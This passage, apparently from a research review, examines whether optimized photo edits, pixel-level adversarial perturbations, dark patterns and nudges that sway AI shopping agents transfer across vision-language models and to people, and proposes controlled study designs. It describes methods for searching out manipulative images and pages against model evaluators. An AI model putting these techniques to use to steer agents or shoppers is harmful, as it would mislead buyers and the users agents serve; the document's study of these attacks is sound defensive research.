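| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 26.0 | 11.5 | 53.7 | 67.6 |

The photographs' effect clearly transferred to other models. CVPO's pictures gained about 46 points over the originals on Gemini 3 Flash and between 35 and 51 points on the other models. Qwen3-VL and GPT-4o responded more strongly than the evaluator did. Cherep and colleagues also used the same image editor to enlarge the originals, so a general preference for that editor's output is unlikely to explain the gains.

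However, 58% to 70% of the total gain, depending on the model, came from the zero-shot edit, which involves no search. That part shows many models respond to presentation, but not that the search found features they share. The further gain from CVPO tests this better. It was 19.1 points on Gemini 3 Flash and averaged 14.3 points on the other eight models, so about three quarters of it carried over.

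The two Gemini models gained the most from the search, which suggests that the search partly fitted that family's preferences. The image editor, also a Gemini model, may have contributed to this fit. Gemini 3 Pro also had the largest further gain from VisualTextGrad, which doesn't use the evaluator's choices to guide its search.

CVPO beat VisualFeedbackDescent on seven of the nine models, although its lead on GPT-5.2 was not significant. The two exceptions were Claude models. Claude Haiku 4.5 preferred the pictures from VisualFeedbackDescent by 13.9 points, while the difference for Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 1.0 point and not significant. Using Gemini 3 Flash to choose the better method would therefore have led to the wrong choice for Claude Haiku 4.5. The pairs on which Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 disagree would be a good place to look for features that only one of them favours.

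These percentages leave out comparisons in which a model changed its answer when the pictures swapped places. If one model did this more often than another, its percentages would be based on fewer clear preferences, so small differences between models may not mean much.

### Why pixel-level changes transfer less

The nearly invisible changes made by Seip and Hein transferred mainly to fine-tuned versions of the models they had attacked. To find changes that work more widely, they also tuned each photograph on three models from different developers at once. This didn't help on commercial models. Averaged over three kinds of prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite chose the product in 24.7% of runs with the altered photograph, compared with 22.0% with the original. For GPT-5.4-nano, the rate fell from 21.6% with the original to 18.2% with the altered photograph.

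*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) offers a possible explanation for why a change to the input can affect two models alike, while a change tailored to one model's internal representations may not affect the other. Models trained on similar data can learn to give similar answers while representing the inputs differently.

For example, suppose one network represents a picture as (2, 5) and uses the first number as its score, while another represents it as (5, 2) and uses the second. Both scores are 2. If brightening the picture changes the representations to (3, 5) and (5, 3), both scores rise to 3. But adding (1, 0) directly to the original representations gives (3, 5) and (6, 2), so only the first network's score rises.

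Gupta and colleagues tested whether changes tuned on some image classifiers also worked on others, using ten classifiers with the same design but different random starting weights. Changes to the pixels worked about as well, or slightly less well, on classifiers they had not been tuned on. Changes made directly to the classifiers' internal activity transferred much less.

Many vision-language models use a separate image encoder to convert a picture into numbers for the language model. Gupta and colleagues suggest that an image therefore acts more like a change to the language model's internal activity than like ordinary input. A pixel pattern tuned to one encoder may have no particular effect on another, but most encoders have probably learned to represent a visible sunset.

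Other work on pixel-level attacks fits this account. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) reports that different encoders give high importance to different regions of the same image. *Revisiting CroPA* (2025) reports that attacks aimed at a particular output transfer much better between models with similar encoders, and that transfer varies widely when the encoders differ.

The difference between visible and pixel-level changes has not yet been shown in a controlled comparison. Cherep and colleagues gave the models two pictures to choose between, while Seip and Hein's agents chose among five products on a shop page that also showed text about each one. A fair comparison would test both kinds of change in the same shop, with the same models.

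### A sound transfer test

Researchers should decide which models to hold out before the search begins, and group them by base model. Ten fine-tuned versions of Qwen3-VL can show how widely an effect spreads within one family, but they are not ten independent confirmations. Researchers should also test transfer in both directions. *Reorienting Adversarial Optimization for Transferable Vision-Language Attacks* (2026) reports that successful transfer from one model to another doesn't imply similar success in reverse, so an interface change found on Gemini may work on Claude even if changes found on Claude fail on Gemini.

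A second proposer, with its own instructions, helps separate the evaluator's preferences from the proposer's tendencies. Pairing each of two proposers with each of two evaluators gives four searches to compare. If both searches with one proposer find golden light and both searches with the other find strong colours, the findings mostly reflect the proposers. If each evaluator leads to the same features with either proposer, the findings more likely reflect the evaluators.

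The finished changes also need two controls. Random changes show how easily any disturbance affects the new model. Matched changes come from the same proposer and are of similar size, but did not win during the search. If L is the log-odds that a model picks the item, the share of the effect that transfers is

(L_new, found − L_new, matched) / (L_source, found − L_source, matched)

Suppose the source model picks a chair 80% of the time with the winning terrace and 60% with a matched change, while a new model picks it 70% and 60% of the time. In log-odds, the winning terrace's advantage over the matched change is 0.98 (1.39 − 0.41) for the source model and 0.44 (0.85 − 0.41) for the new one, so about 45% of the effect transfers. Without the matched control, the share would be 0.85 / 1.39, or 61%, because some of the apparent transfer would come from changes that the search had not selected.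 All four percentages should come from new runs.

Researchers should repeat the test when a model changes, even if its name stays almost the same. When Google replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash Preview with Gemini 2.5 Flash, Allouah and colleagues repeated part of their shopping experiment. The earlier version slightly avoided products in the top row, while the new one favoured them. One fitness watch's share fell by 25.1 percentage points, although the products and their listings were the same.

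A model's results can also change without an announced replacement. Allouah and colleagues ran the same tests in early August and late September 2025 and found no significant change for Claude Sonnet 4 or GPT-4.1. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, however, being in the top row multiplied a product's odds of being chosen by about 1.4 in August and 1.9 in September. Rerunning saved pages takes much less work than a new search and can show whether an old finding still holds, but finding preferences that are new to the updated model requires another search.

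## Testing whether the findings hold for people

A change that works on many models may still have no effect on people. If it does affect people, a seller could develop manipulative pages cheaply on models and then use them on shoppers. Whether people respond to the same changes also affects how to judge the agent, because an agent that prefers the same pictures as its user may just be choosing what the user would have chosen. Tricks designed for people can also work on agents, but researchers have to test each direction separately.

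### Restaged photographs

Cherep and colleagues also showed people the photographs from their searches. In the first of three online experiments, 64 people each made 30 choices between two versions of the same hotel, house, job candidate or product. They chose the originals 29% to 30% of the time and the final versions 62% to 68% of the time, depending on the search method. The table splits this rise into the part from the zero-shot edit, which involved no search, and the part the search added. The figures are in percentage points, and those for models are averages over all nine.

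| Search method | Zero-shot edit, people | Zero-shot edit, models | Added by search, people | Added by search, models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VisualTextGrad | 32.1 | 27.0 | −0.6 | 9.8 |
| VisualFeedbackDescent | 25.7 | 25.0 | 12.8 | 19.6 |
| CVPO | 29.9 | 27.3 | 7.5 | 14.9 |

The zero-shot edit influenced people at least as much as it influenced the models. The searches added less for people than for the models, and only VisualFeedbackDescent's gain was statistically significant. CVPO's narrowly missed the threshold (p = 0.057). On individual tasks, the only significant gain from search was VisualFeedbackDescent's on houses, from 46% to 75%.

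Part of what the searches added probably appeals to models more than to people. Noise in people's answers, for instance from participants who weren't paying attention, probably doesn't explain the whole difference. It would also have shrunk the effect of the zero-shot edit, and that effect was no smaller for people than for models.

In the second experiment, 50 people compared the three methods' final pictures with each other. They chose CVPO's 52% of the time, VisualTextGrad's 51% and VisualFeedbackDescent's 48%, and none of the differences was significant. Cherep and colleagues caution that the study was too small to detect slight preferences. But the models had chosen VisualTextGrad's pictures only 13% to 31% of the time, and a dislike that strong would have been obvious in people too, since the standard error for VisualTextGrad's hotels was about 3 points.

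Whatever makes the models less likely to choose these pictures doesn't seem to put people off. For hotels, VisualTextGrad's beige and grey rooms had a small lead over CVPO's ochre and emerald ones, though the difference was not significant. Strong colour is therefore a good candidate for a feature that sways models but not people, though nobody has tested it separately on these pictures.

The third experiment tested image normalization, which evens out the differences between two pictures, on 40 people. Without normalization, people preferred the final picture to the original 66% to 83% of the time, depending on the task. After three passes of normalization, they preferred it 50% to 58% of the time. People had probably been responding largely to the lighting, backgrounds and props.

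### Faint pixel changes

Anyone can see that restaged photographs look different, so their effect on people isn't surprising. Pixel-level attacks on image classifiers are a harder test. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) tuned such attacks on a group of neural networks and then tested them on people.

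First, 38 people glimpsed altered photographs and chose between two labels for each, such as dog and cat. Their error rate was 4 to 9 percentage points higher when the alteration pushed networks towards the wrong label than when the researchers had flipped the same alteration upside down, which keeps its strength but mostly removes its effect on networks. However, these alterations were fairly strong and may have hidden parts of the picture that people needed.

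The later experiments used weaker alterations, of at most 2 to 16 steps on the usual 255-step scale for each pixel, and gave people as long as they liked. Participants saw two altered copies of one photograph and had to say which looked more like a cat, for example, even when the photograph showed no cat. Since both copies showed the same thing, the visible content gave no reason to prefer either. Nearly 400 people took part in each of three versions:

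| The two copies | Choices in the predicted direction, above chance |
|---|---|
| One altered towards the photograph's true class, one away from it | 3 to 5 points |
| One altered towards a wrong class, one with the same alteration mirrored | 5 to 7 points |
| Each altered towards a different wrong class | 5 to 7 points |

These ranges are 95% confidence intervals. The mirrored copies show that the effect is more than a reaction to noise in general. The last version also rules out that people just picked the copy that looked less like its true class, because both copies were altered towards a wrong class. Alterations that affected a network outside the original group more strongly also tended to affect people more strongly.

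The effect on people is real but small. The same alterations usually control a network's answer, but people followed them only slightly more often than chance, and only when they had nothing else to go on. A shopper comparing laptops also has prices and reviews. Seip and Hein's altered product photographs may therefore have some effect on people, but this study gives no reason to expect a large one on sales.

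An earlier dispute shows how much such results depend on the options people are given. In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) showed people pictures that look like abstract patterns or television static but that networks confidently label as objects, and asked them to guess the machine's label. When the only other option was a random label, people picked the machine's label 74% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. With 48 labels to choose from, 88% of the participants still did better than chance.

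Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) reanalysed these results in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* The 88% is the share of participants who beat chance, which someone could do by matching the machine on only 2 of 48 pictures. By this measure, 45% of blindfolded people would appear to agree with the machine. The average participant matched it on about 10% of the pictures, which is well above the 2% expected from guessing but far from general agreement.

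Dujmović and colleagues then changed the alternatives. One picture contained a glowing orange curve, which the network called a volcano. They offered people "volcano" alongside "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp", all of which could also have such a curve. For ten pictures tested this way, agreement fell from 49.8% with random alternatives to 28.5%, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. When the alternatives were random, people had apparently used the colour to rule out unsuitable labels and then guessed among the rest.

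The agreement disappeared with other sets of pictures. When Dujmović and colleagues generated their own static-like pictures, people matched the network at chance level, and no single picture produced agreement significantly above chance. They also tested pictures for which any two of ten networks gave the same label more than 90% of the time. When people had to choose between closely competing labels for these pictures, they picked the networks' label less often than chance. Whether an effect transfers between models is therefore a poor guide to whether it transfers to people.

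The two sets of results are compatible. Dujmović and colleagues accept that people can be slightly sensitive to patterns that fool networks, and Veerabadran and colleagues later measured that sensitivity with better controls. The experiments by Dujmović and colleagues undermine the stronger idea that people and networks recognise objects in the same way. A study of web pages could wrongly conclude that people and agents respond to the same features if it compared a winning page only with a plain one. People might prefer the winner for something as general as its brightness, which many losing pages share.

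### Searches run on a model of human choice

A search can also use a model trained to imitate people as its evaluator. In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) trained recurrent neural networks to predict people's choices in simple tasks. They then used reinforcement learning to train an adversary that steered these simulated people towards a target, and finally tried the adversary on real people. They used three tasks:

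- **Choice:** People repeatedly picked one of two options to win rewards. The adversary decided when each option would pay, but had to assign both the same number of rewards. People picked the option it favoured about 70% of the time.
- **Response inhibition:** People pressed a key for one symbol and held back for another. By arranging the order of the symbols, the adversary caused almost a quarter more errors than a random order did.
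- **Social decisions:** People decided how much money to entrust to a partner, who decided how much to give back. The adversary played the partner and could learn either to maximise its own earnings or to even out the two players' earnings.

The choice task is the most useful model for a study of interfaces because it has a good built-in control. Both options were assigned the same number of rewards, so the adversary had to influence choices through the timing of rewards and could not simply give the target option more. The results are weak evidence about web agents because the simulated people had learned from human choices in those same tasks. But they show that a search can find a manipulation that works on people without involving people in the search.

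The imitation doesn't have to be very accurate either. *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) describes models of how people respond to an AI system's advice and explanations. The models' average accuracy was only a little above 65%, yet explanations altered using them moved people's decisions towards a target, often without people noticing anything odd.

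Manipulation also doesn't always need a sophisticated method. Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, ran a randomized trial with 233 people who made financial and emotional decisions with an AI system. A system with a simple manipulative objective could sway them as effectively as one that also used established psychological strategies. Similarly, the editor's first attempt at restaging the photographs had most of the effect on people.

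### Dark patterns on people and agents

Dark patterns provide a test in the opposite direction, because designers developed them for people. Cuvin and colleagues gave 200 people the same tasks, instructions and web pages as their agents, without mentioning dark patterns. On the generated sites, the patterns succeeded in 31.0% of people's attempts, compared with more than 70% for four of the six agents. People also completed 81% of the tasks, far more than any agent, so their lower rate wasn't a result of getting stuck.

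The table shows how often, in percent, each type of pattern worked on people.

| Type | Generated sites | Real sites |
|---|---|---|
| Sneaking | 54.5 | 31.2 |
| Obstruction | 44.0 | 47.4 |
| Forced action | 33.8 | 46.2 |
| Misdirection | 23.3 | 34.8 |
| Urgency | 22.7 | 13.8 |
| Social proof | 17.7 | 20.0 |
| All types | 31.0 | 33.4 |

People and agents differ in how often manipulation works on them overall and in which types work best. Social proof was the least effective type on people using the generated sites but one of the most effective on agents. Sneaking worked on people slightly more often than on the most resistant agent. The figures for real sites are less certain for some types because that set has only four urgency tasks, five obstruction tasks and six social proof tasks.

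Guo, Wolfe and colleagues (2025), in *SusBench*, found that people and agents avoided dark patterns at almost the same rate. They used a browser extension to insert dark patterns, such as a pre-selected subscription or a pop-up with a faint close button, into 55 live shopping and service websites. The 29 people avoided 67.5% of the patterns, and the five agents avoided between 62.4% and 68.3%. The overall difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.18). The study could have missed a gap of a few percentage points, but not one of 30 or 40.

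People fell for about a third of the patterns in both studies. Nearly all of the difference between the studies is in the agents' results, even though they share several models. GPT-5 fell for 70.8% of the patterns on the generated sites in *DECEPTICON* and 31.7% of those in *SusBench*. The agent software also differed, but the differences in patterns and tasks probably explain more of the gap.

In *SusBench*, for example, social proof might promote a free trial that the user hadn't asked for, next to a button reading "No, thanks". Agents avoided it more than 92% of the time, which they could do just by following their instructions. Instructions help less when the user wants the best air fryer and the two options are equal, as in *DECEPTICON*. Any general claim that agents are easier to manipulate than people therefore depends on the mixture of tasks.

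In *SusBench*, people and agents also found the same types of manipulative design hard. Both avoided guilt-inducing wording about nine times in ten, but mostly failed with hidden information, pre-selected options and confusingly worded buttons. Similar failure rates can have different causes, so people and agents may not share the same underlying weaknesses. Several participants told Guo and colleagues that they dismissed pop-ups by reflex, without reading them. That habit protects people from obvious sales pitches but not from pre-ticked boxes.

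The agents' failures depended partly on how they received the page. Agents that saw only screenshots avoided 65.5% of pop-up advertisements, while those that also read the page's code avoided 93% to 100%. People, who have to find the close button by eye, avoided 86%. The agents that saw only screenshots did best with advertisements disguised as ordinary buttons. The software that read the code sometimes marked such a button without including the small "Advertisement" label above it. People and agents might therefore click the same false button for unrelated reasons.

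The participants in *SusBench* had a median age of 25, were well educated and shopped online at least weekly. Guo and colleagues cite earlier evidence that older and less educated people are more susceptible to some dark patterns. An agent that resists dark patterns as well as these participants did could still do better or worse than the person it is shopping for.

### Nudges

Web pages also influence choices without deceiving anyone, for example by suggesting a default. In *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges*, Cherep, Maes and Singh (2025) compared eight language models with people who had played the same game in an earlier study. Each basket in the game holds several kinds of prize, in hidden quantities. The player knows what each kind is worth, spends points to uncover the quantities, and then picks a basket. If prize A is worth 10 points and prize B is worth 20, a basket with four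 of A and five of B is worth 140 points.

In half of the games in one experiment, the player could straight away accept a default basket, which was the one with the most prizes regardless of their value. The default was usually a good choice, though not always the best.

| Player | Points without a default | Points with a default |
|---|---|---|
| People | 160.9 | 174.9 |
| GPT-4o | 162.7 | 179.5 |
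| o3-mini | 158.9 | 179.5 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 148.3 | 179.5 |
| GPT-4o mini | 143.0 | 179.5 |

The four models earned quite different amounts without the default, but their estimated scores with it were identical to two decimal places, as one would expect if they accepted it almost every time. People accepted the default less consistently and earned slightly less than the models. The models remained sensitive to nudges even when they were asked to reason step by step or shown examples of human play.

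The researchers call the models "hypersensitive", but that helped them in this game. Random play earns 150 points and the best possible play about 184, so accepting the default was a sensible way to avoid spending points on information. The same habit hurts the buyer when a shop chooses the default for its own benefit. The models in this study are old, and the game was text only. But GPT-6 Luna, a much newer model, also tended to keep broad permissions that a page had preselected.

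The study also tested whether a nudge that researchers had optimized for people would help language models. The earlier work included a mathematical model of how people decide whether information is worth getting. That model can calculate which numbers to uncover at the start to help a person most. Uncovering those numbers also raised some language models' scores.

### Shared appeal or shared weakness

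The effects of the restaged photographs on people have a simple explanation that involves no weakness. Cherep and colleagues told their image editor to make each hotel "more appealing to travelers", and one of CVPO's judges had to choose the version that "would make more people interested in booking it". The search was therefore partly for what people like, so it isn't surprising that people liked the results.

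If that is the whole explanation, an agent that picks the sunlit hotel room is doing roughly what a good human assistant would do. But people and agents would share a weakness if a change moved both away from what they would choose with the facts clearly in front of them.

The results so far suggest a mixture of appeal that people and models share and effects more specific to models. The zero-shot edit couldn't exploit quirks found during a search, so its similar effect on people and models looks like shared appeal. The searches used feedback or repeated criticism, and their additional effect carried over less well to people. Neither comparison gives good evidence of a shared weakness. VisualFeedbackDescent's significant gain with people could mean that it found a shared weakness or that it produced nicer pictures.

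The other studies avoid this problem to different degrees. Veerabadran and colleagues tuned their alterations towards a class such as "cat", not towards a likeable picture, but their participants judged what a picture resembled rather than choosing something to buy. Dark patterns often have a clearly unwanted result, such as a vase added to an order for flowers, and good taste is not a plausible explanation for that. When the task is to buy the best of several similar products, the confound still applies, because popularity may be a fair reason to choose one.

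To test whether the findings hold for people, researchers need a task in which one choice is better than the other and people can recognise afterwards that they chose wrongly. Asking people which picture they find more attractive can't settle this, because a flattering photograph of a bad laptop might get a high rating and still mislead the buyer.

### A test to separate them

The following design could distinguish the two explanations for a photograph of a laptop:

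1. Choose pairs of laptops in which one is better by the user's stated criteria, for example because it has more memory and costs less. Put these facts on the page for both people and agents.
2. Edit only the worse laptop's photograph. Use one edit that won a search against an agent and a matched edit that didn't win.
3. Have a separate group of people rate both edits for attractiveness, and keep only the pairs of edits with about equal ratings.
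4. Show each participant one version of each page, chosen at random. Run the agents on the same pages, and count how often people and agents pick the worse laptop.
5. Afterwards, show participants the facts about both laptops side by side, without photographs, and let them change their choice.

The important comparison is between the winning edit and the matched edit, which people find equally attractive. If the winning edit succeeded only because it appeals to people, the matched edit should work equally well.

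| Effect of the winning edit, compared with the matched edit | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Neither agents nor people pick the worse laptop more often | The agents responded to general appeal, or the edit won the search by luck |
| Only agents pick it more often | The agents have a weakness that people don't share |
| Both pick it more often, and people then change their minds | People and agents share a weakness |
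| Both pick it more often, and people keep their choice | The edit offers something people value that the ratings missed |

Participants who saw the matched edit should get the same chance to reconsider, since some people change their minds whatever they saw. The page with the original photograph is also worth including, because comparing the edited pages with it shows how much any attractive edit raises the number of mistakes. That increase matters to shoppers even if the winning edit causes no more mistakes than the matched one.

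The researchers should publish their prediction before they collect any data. It should state the direction and size of the effect, which participants they will exclude, and what result would count against a shared weakness. Suppose they predict that people will pick the worse laptop 20% of the time with the matched edit and 28% with the winning one. To have an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 0.05 level, they need about

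n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

choices for each edit, where p₁ and p₂ are the two predicted rates. That comes to 443. If the difference were only 4 points, closer to the effects of faint pixel changes, they would need about 1,680. The real numbers should be larger because several choices by the same person are not independent. Without a calculation like this, a study might find no effect on people only because it had too few participants.

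A similar design can test whether edits that influence people also influence agents. The search would evaluate edits using people's choices, or a model trained on them, and researchers would test the winning and matched edits on agents not used in the search. Researchers can't ask agents to reconsider in quite the same way as people, but they can rerun the agents on a page that contains only the facts.

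Informed consent is difficult because warning participants about manipulation would change how they shop. Guo and colleagues described their study as a simulated online shopping experiment, asked for consent to publish anonymized records and had approval from an ethics board. They checked the patterns beforehand for extreme shaming language, and afterwards explained the study's true purpose and the types of dark pattern. In a new study, researchers could also tell participants at the start that part of the purpose is being withheld, and let them withdraw their data after learning the full purpose. The study should not involve real purchases or payment details.

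Researchers need to tell participants afterwards what they added to the websites. In *SusBench*, 25 of the 29 participants believed the inserted patterns came from the websites. Without a correction, they might have blamed real shops for tricks the researchers had created.
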